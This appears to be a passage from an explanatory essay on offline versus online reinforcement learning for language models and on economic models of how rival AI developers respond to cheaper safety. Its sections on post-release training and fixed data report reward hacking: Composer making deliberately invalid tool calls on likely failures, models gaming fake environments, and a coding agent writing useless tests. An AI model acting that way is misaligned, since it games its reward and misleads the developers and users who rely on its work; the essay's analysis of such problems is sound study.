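Here, r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over all possible next actions a′, including those that never appear in the records. If the network overrates one untried action, it also learns to overrate the earlier actions that lead to it.

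These errors can be very large even with the standard safeguard of training several networks and using the lowest estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this safeguard in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On three sets of records from a simulated hopping robot, the lowest estimate from 20 networks still exceeded the actual total reward by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

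### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimates for actions that the records seldom cover. Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error, so that training minimises

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared error)

The squared error measures how far the estimates are from their targets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favours and raises those for recorded actions. Where the policy exactly matches the recorded behaviour, the two effects cancel out.

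The result is easy to calculate for a single decision, such as the choice of route. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes route a, D(a) the route's share of the records and r(a) its average recorded reward.

1. The part of the expression that depends on Q(a) is α(π(a) − D(a))Q(a) + ½D(a)(Q(a) − r(a))².
2. Its slope is α(π(a) − D(a)) + D(a)(Q(a) − r(a)), which is zero at the minimum.
3. Therefore Q(a) = r(a) − α(π(a)/D(a) − 1).

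With α = 1 and a policy that takes the shortcut half the time, the shortcut's estimate drops by 0.5/0.01 − 1 = 49, from 14 to −35. The policy then shifts towards the usual route, which shrinks the penalty, until the two estimates are equal.

| α | Trips on the shortcut | True average reward if the shortcut is worth 5 | True average reward if it is worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 14 |
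| 0.1 | 41% | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 9.8 | 10.2 |

The last column shows the drawback of pessimism. A single good trip looks the same in the records whether it was lucky or typical, so a pessimistic learner passes up real improvements along with false ones. Quantilizers have the same drawback for a similar reason, since they cap the ratio π(a)/D(a) at 1/q.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely no higher than its true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. The proof covers simple estimators and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In the hopping tests, the method's estimates were 7 to 43 points too low. The next table gives the hopping robot's scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

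| Source of the records | RL without pessimism | Plain imitation | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| A mediocre robot | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| An expert robot | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Random actions and an expert, mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

Pessimism helped most with the mixed records, where the learner had to pick out the good examples. It helped little with records of random actions, which seldom show a robot hopping well. A simulated robot hand that learned from human demonstrations scored below 10 on three of four tasks. Newer methods try to avoid unnecessary pessimism. One, described in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026), updates its estimates from several recorded steps at a time. The paper reports that it consistently outperforms methods that use one step.

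### Learning from pairs of answers

For a language model, an action is a piece of text. A popular way to train one offline is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. DPO compares the model π with a reference copy π_ref, often the model as it was before this training, and minimises

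−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that developers choose. The result falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO is simple and takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

But the DPO formula depends only on the probabilities of the two recorded answers. Suppose the reference copy gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%. Training could change these to 3% and 2%, or to 1% and two thirds of 1%. Both changes get the same score, because each triples the preferred answer's odds relative to the rejected one. In the second case, though, both answers become rarer and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has rated, so DPO cannot detect whether they are worse.

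Online methods rate answers that the current version of the model writes. In online DPO, the model writes new answers at every training step, and a program ranks them. The program can be an answer checker or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO then strengthens the correct answers in proportion to 0.75 and weakens the wrong ones in proportion to 0.25.

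Both methods can run on isolated computers because the fresh answers do not have to reach a real user or website. A developer can therefore get the benefits of online training while using a sealed simulator.

### Explanations that failed

In 2024 it was unclear why language models should need to train on fresh answers. Online methods often relied on a reward model trained on the same human ratings that DPO used directly, so they had no extra human judgements to learn from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training at Google DeepMind, using a close relative of DPO. Most of the models had 770 million parameters, and a larger model with 11 billion judged the answers in place of humans.

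The researchers compared models whose output had moved equally far from the starting model's. Online training generally did better on all four tasks (summaries, helpfulness, chat and harmlessness). They then tested five explanations for the difference.

| Suggested explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on everything an online run had produced, in random order | Little improvement, except on chat |
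| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online model | Only slight improvement |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Check how often each model favours the better of two recorded answers | Offline models did this better but wrote worse answers |
| The training formula is at fault | Simply imitate the preferred answers | The gap remained, except on chat |
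| The models are too small | Use models with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test is the most informative. It shows that the order of the data mattered, because the same data in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. In an online run, the current model produces each answer, but slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers can be a little out of date. Variety still seems to matter in some cases, because random order worked about as well as online training when the models only imitated preferred answers.

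Tang and colleagues also saw the problem with DPO's formula in practice. Preferred answers from the records became less likely during training, and the drop was largest in the offline runs. Offline training worked best when at least some of the recorded answers resembled what the starting model would have written.

### How fresh the answers must be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, directly varied how fresh the training answers were. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. One copy wrote the answers while another learned from them. Every s training updates, the researchers replaced the writer with a copy of the current learner. Training is fully online at s = 1, offline if the writer is never replaced, and semi-online in between.

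They trained some models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and others on real users' requests, using a reward model to score the responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the responses.

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.2 |
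| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not tested | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in mathematics (6.3 of 11.3 points) and a little under half on Arena-Hard (10.4 of 22.6). In mathematics, replacing the model that generates the training answers once every 100 updates was enough to close the gap. General requests needed more frequent replacement, although on another benchmark of such requests, replacing the model every 10 updates (s = 10) came close to fully online training (81.6% against 83.1%).

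A semi-online schedule could make training easier to supervise. With s = 100, a run of 1,500 updates uses 15 versions of the model to write answers, while a fully online run uses 1,500. A company could test each of the 15 before it makes any attempts, and search each batch of answers for cheating before the model learns from it. But the schedule doesn't reduce the number of attempts, so it offers little protection if a single attempt can do serious harm.

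Fresh attempts also gave the models more chances to exploit a flawed reward. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers to general requests grew longer in online and semi-online training. Online training on general requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### How much recent reasoning depends on online training

Developers often credit online RL with the rise of reasoning models, but fixed data can supply much of the same ability. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published scores for each stage in the training of the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The model with 7 billion parameters first imitated fixed worked examples, then learned from fixed pairs of answers with DPO, and finally went through online RL. These are its scores on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

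| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 57.6% |
| DPO | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Online RL | 71.6% | 64.6% |

Online RL raised the score on one test by about 2 points and lowered it on the other by 3. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each change equals less than one problem.

This doesn't make online RL unnecessary. A longer online RL run improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, and the gains had not yet levelled off. The worked examples also included reasoning written by other models, which may have learned to reason through online RL. If so, a company that trains on such examples can avoid online RL only because someone else has done it. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to supply those examples.

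Results from two February 2026 papers seem to conflict on whether training needs fresh answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. Training on fresh answers made the reasoning much shorter and accuracy held up, but using a fixed set of answers with the same training formula shortened it only modestly and performance fell substantially. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and coding problems while using older answers, and needed fewer answers than GRPO did.

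The second method reuses answers the model wrote earlier in the same training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls data "off-policy" if they come from anything other than the current model, and treats whether the dataset is fixed as a separate question. The model in the second paper still made new attempts, so its success doesn't show that a fixed dataset alone is enough. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) attributes such successes to the same caution that conservative Q-learning adds deliberately.

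Some researchers defend fixed data. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline RL is a strong alternative for mathematical reasoning, partly because generating answers is much faster when it is separate from training. It names distribution shift as the main theoretical concern. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) argues that human-written programs are close to what a language model would write, since the model first learned from human text. That fits Tang and colleagues' finding about answers that resemble the starting model's own. The argument weakens as training continues, because the model changes while the data stay the same.

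### Learning after release

A frozen model cannot learn anything lasting from its users. An assistant that misreads a company's date format on Monday will misread it again on Friday unless someone adds the correction to its instructions or to notes it can read.

So far, such notes are a weak substitute for learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents professional tasks with five levels, where later levels build on experience from earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of models and agent software, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system finished all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned, and that keeping past work in the prompt worked better than a dedicated memory system.

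Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, instead keeps training its Composer model after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates the model's parameters.
3. It runs automatic tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse.
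4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

In a comparison run on real users, the number of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell 3.13% and waiting time fell 10.3%. The company measured these gains itself, and they are modest, though gains from many cycles could add up. A developer that freezes its model forgoes these gains, at least until the next version.

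When a new version appears every few hours, the developers have time to run automatic tests on each one but not for weeks of outside evaluation. The reward also now comes from users, whom the model can influence. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

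Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training, but argue that it is also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. This is persuasive for failures that users can see, but a programmer may keep code with a hidden security flaw, and the model then earns a reward for writing it.

A model's behaviour can still change after its parameters are frozen. An assistant that reads its own notes can act differently in its hundredth session than in its first, so developers need to test it with a full memory as well as an empty one.

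### Whether fixed data makes a model safe

Learning from records prevents accidents during training, but the records can teach bad behaviour. If a company trains a customer-service agent on records in which staff received credit for closing complaints without resolving them, the agent will learn to do the same. Pessimism keeps the agent close to the records, so it won't help if the practice was common.

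A model can also exploit errors in ratings it cannot change. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, answer quality rose and then fell as training continued, both offline and online. The models were getting better at satisfying an imperfect measure of what the judge wanted. Text without ratings can also affect a model's behavior. Stories about well-behaved AI systems made Tice and colleagues' models less misaligned, so stories about badly behaved ones could plausibly make models more misaligned.

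A sealed simulator protects people outside it, but a model can still learn to cheat in one. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary coding agent learned to write useless tests without dealing with a real user. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks to earn more reward.

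A model trained on records meets unfamiliar situations once people use it. Kumar and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning corrects the estimates for unfamiliar actions, but the policy may still reach unfamiliar states. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading somewhere the records don't cover, the chance of this happening within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of a car sliding off the road, so a system trained on them learns little about how to recover. Strict offline training can therefore move accidents from training to use, where they may hurt more people.

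If a good simulator exists, as it does for coding, a developer can avoid much of this trade-off by training a model on fixed data first and then letting it practise in the simulator, isolated from the real world. The choice is harder in medicine, where a simulated patient may respond to a drug differently from a real one. A hospital may reasonably prefer a system that learned only from past cases, even if it never finds a better treatment than the ones its doctors have tried.

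## How competing developers respond when safety gets cheaper

Better engineering has reduced the performance that developers lose to filters, constraints on robots and data rules. AI may not become safer as a result, because a developer with rivals may use the improvement to build a more powerful system. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this form of risk compensation in a 2022 working paper. In their safety-performance trade-off model, each developer picks a point on a Pareto frontier between safety and performance. Choosing more performance and less safety raises the developer's chance of beating its rivals, but also raises the chance of a disaster.

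### Two companies and a safety breakthrough

In a simplified example with invented numbers, companies A and B each choose a performance level, measured in points. A company with 100 points wins the market against a rival with 50 two times in three (100/150). Each point also adds 1/300 to the chance that the company's system causes a disaster, which would leave both companies with nothing.

Let x be the disaster risk that A accepts and y the risk that B accepts.

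1. Performance is proportional to risk, so A wins without a disaster with probability x/(x + y) × (1 − x) × (1 − y).
2. For a given y, this probability is highest when x² + 2xy = y.
3. The companies are identical, so they settle where x = y. Then 3x² = x, and x = 1/3.

Each company therefore builds a system with 100 points. The chance that at least one of these systems causes a disaster is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%.

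If a breakthrough halves the risk per point to 1/600 and both companies stay at 100 points, each wins safely with a probability of 34.7%. But A can raise its own chance to 37.5% by moving to 150 points, and B has the same incentive. The formula in step 1 contains only the two risks, so the companies again settle at a risk of 1/3 each, which now corresponds to 200 points.

| | Performance of each | Chance of disaster | Each company's chance of winning safely |
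|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 100 | 56% | 22% |
| After it, if neither company reacts | 100 | 31% | 35% |
| After it, once both have reacted | 200 | 56% | 22% |

Both companies would prefer the outcome in the middle row, but neither can stay there unless the other does too. The breakthrough still benefits customers, who get a system with twice the performance if no disaster happens, but it doesn't help people who wanted a lower risk.

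### When cheaper safety does reduce risk

Suppose nobody can yet build a system with more than 120 points of performance. A small safety breakthrough still leaves the risk unchanged, because the companies use it to move closer to that limit. Once they reach the limit, they can't turn further safety improvements into performance, so the risk falls.

| Risk per point | Performance of each | Chance of disaster |
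|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 100 | 56% |
| 1/360 | 120 | 56% |
| 1/600 | 120 | 36% |
| 1/1,200 | 120 | 19% |

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring the 2022 model, describes the same pattern. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless. If both companies ignored the risk, they would start at 120 points with a 64% chance of disaster, and halving the risk per point would immediately lower that chance to 36%. The benefit would be smaller if the research also helped them build more powerful systems.

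Cheaper safety can raise the total risk in the 2022 model. According to Modeling Cooperation, this happens only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, a combination it considers highly unlikely in practice.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows that a developer without rivals can also overcompensate, adding so much capability in response to safety research that the overall risk rises. Suppose an AI with capability C turns out to be safe with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety research. The developer gets C + v if the AI is safe and nothing if it isn't, where v is the value of life without the AI. The best choice is C = S − v, or no AI at all if S is below v. With v = 1, the developer builds nothing when S = 1, so the chance of survival is 100%. It falls to 61% when S = 2 and 41% when S = 10. Early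 improvements in aircraft safety had a similar effect, because if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements made flying much safer, because pilots have little to gain from flying more recklessly.

Trammell therefore expects strong compensation only where safety concerns are holding people back a lot. Many studies of ordinary drivers found little or no compensation, while studies of NASCAR races, where slightly more speed often wins, found a great deal. A reader of the essay doubted that AI developers were showing any "meaningful restraint" that making safety easier could undo. Trammell largely agreed, but thought this could well change as AI became more dangerous.

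In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. When safety research becomes more productive, the companies speed up, which cancels only part of the gain in safety. Gan assumes that the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a published scenario rather than an estimate. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

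*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the opposite tendency. In its model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible only when the leader gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. Faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, because a company that keeps to the threshold gives up less profit when the threshold rises quickly. But both companies may still race, even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can. A safety breakthrough could therefore speed up a race or help end it, depending partly on whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

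### Cheaper computing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing rather than safety gets cheaper. Each developer divides its computing between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

- p = B × (computing for performance)^β
- s = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing by c, its safety odds are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). For identical developers, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster more likely when θ exceeds α/β.

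Suppose α and β are both 1/2, and lower prices let everyone use four times as much computing. Performance doubles. The odds of avoiding disaster double if θ = 0, stay the same if θ = 1, and halve if θ = 2. Halving the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, for example, reduces the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 67%.

The effect of a subsidy depends on its size and on who receives it. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest one can backfire if the rivals cut corners to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of people playing a two-player race, reports this behaviour in its title. Helping the more careful of two developers often makes matters worse, unless its rival thinks safety is almost effortless. Jensen and colleagues found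 these patterns by solving the model for many chosen values, which does not prove that they hold in general. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

### A tax that changes as AI advances

The safety tax, meaning the extra effort needed to make AI safe, will probably rise and then fall as AI develops. AI about as capable as people can do serious damage, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, but it would struggle to build a power base that threatened humanity. Preventing that outcome may therefore take fairly little effort at first. Later, researchers with help from much more capable AI may learn to build systems that reason safely by design and need little supervision. The safety tax would therefore peak between these stages,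 when AI is somewhat more capable than people.

In that middle period, AI may automate capabilities research sooner than safety research, because benchmark scores are easier to measure than trustworthiness. That would raise the safety tax, though automating safety research faster would lower it. AI might also help companies and governments reach agreements, which would make a high tax easier to tolerate.

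The fall in the tax at the end is the least certain part, because it depends on very capable AI being good at questions nobody can settle by experiment. Language models have tended to do best where answers are easy to check. If the tax peaks in the middle, developers will need the most restraint at that point. By Trammell's reasoning, that is also when they will have the most restraint to give up when a new safety method lowers the tax.

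### Effective measures and visible ones

The models so far assume that a developer trades performance for safety efficiently, choosing the measures that reduce risk most for a given loss of performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) explains when this is realistic. Redwood, which studies safeguards against misaligned AI, considers a developer that worries about the right dangers but has to hurry, perhaps because a reckless rival is a year behind. Such a developer will adopt any safety method that reduces performance little enough. It may also give up more performance for safety after its own AI research speeds up, because a longer lead gives it time to spare.

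A developer less concerned about safety can also make efficient choices if well-informed employees bargain with it. For example, employees could threaten to resign unless the company accepts a 2% slowdown for safety. They can choose which measures to ask for and, as insiders, see whether the company adopts them.

Companies choose safety measures differently when the pressure comes from people who know less than they do. Suppose either of two measures would slow a company down by 2%. Monitoring its internal agents would cut the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points, while publishing longer safety reports would cut it by half a point. To satisfy a regulator or worried customers, the company may choose the reports, because outsiders never see the monitor. Outside assessors are similarly limited because they must concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience. Lawmakers often have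 to name specific measures in advance, after companies have lobbied to change the laws.

A legal limit on total risk would in theory restore efficiency, because each company would look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Redwood doubts that governments will set such a limit honestly. It expects developers to impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed those figures would take far more drastic action than setting a threshold. Redwood therefore recommends judging a proposal by both its cost and its political feasibility, including how easily outsiders can understand and verify it.

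### Whether outsiders can check a limit

Verification arguably matters more than cost. Competing companies will rarely restrain themselves for the public's benefit, so they have to be made to, and a government can enforce a limit only if it can tell who is breaking it. Companies will complain about any rule, so their complaints about the expense should carry little weight. The word "tax" also favours them, because it makes a safety rule sound like a burden on business.

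But enforcement is never perfect, so cost still affects whether people obey. A company that dislikes a rule can hire lawyers to find loopholes, risk a fine or move its work abroad. Suppose the fine is $100 million and inspectors catch one violation in ten. A company that cares only about money will obey rules that cost it less than $10 million. If inspectors catch eight in ten, it will obey rules that cost less than $80 million. Making a limit cheaper and easier to check both help, and the two sides differ mainly in which they emphasize.

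The five levers differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

| Lever | What outsiders can check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter planning horizon | Training code and rewards, if the developer shares them | Changes to the training that the developer hides |
| Constraints | Behaviour in tests, such as refusals or collisions | An internal copy that runs without the filter |
| Human in the loop | Records of who approved what | Whether anyone read the request |
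| Fewer sensors and actuators | A car's equipment and roads, a machine's network connection | A forgotten or concealed connection |
| Fixed training data | Whether the parameters of a downloadable model have changed | The original data, and updates on the company's own servers |

Road limits are the easiest to check, because anyone can see an empty driver's seat on a freeway. Network limits come next, although in Anthropic's 2026 incidents even the testers didn't know that the internet was connected. Human approval is easy to document, but the records don't show whether the review was meaningful. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw would have left a complete record of approvals. A short planning horizon is probably the hardest to check, because a model could behave well whether or not it was trained with that limit.

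### What developers said and did in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. According to Lawfare, the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It declined to pause alone, arguing that this would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). Each company in the two-company example is in the same position, since it would hold back if it could count on the other to do so.

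Support for slowing down grew after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established".

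Developers' actions were more mixed. OpenAI twice paused some of its training, which is the kind of restraint that Trammell's reader had found missing. But within days of reports of Pachocki's warning, it also released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) says people hailed as a "generational leap". Slowing down only until safety improves also fits the trade-off model, since better safety methods would then lead to faster development. Anthropic has already done this on a small scale, by giving Claude more access to its internal systems as it got better at preventing accidents.

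In Gan's model of a race between three companies, one company can achieve little alone. If one slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut the share of computing they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three followed the same rule. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving faster. Audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work.

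A joint slowdown would also need a way to detect cheating, because a company that secretly sped up would gain on its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer companies can keep new models secret.

Agreeing on a slowdown may also be illegal. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers coordinate their pace and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Altman welcomed common safety requirements but said that companies don't need to wait for an exemption. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly gives customers less for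 their money.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

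Gan's model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from price agreements. But it has no prices or customers, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The plaintiffs stress that no government agency compelled the slowdown. A law that set the same pace for every developer would probably avoid that objection, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh fear that such intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits.
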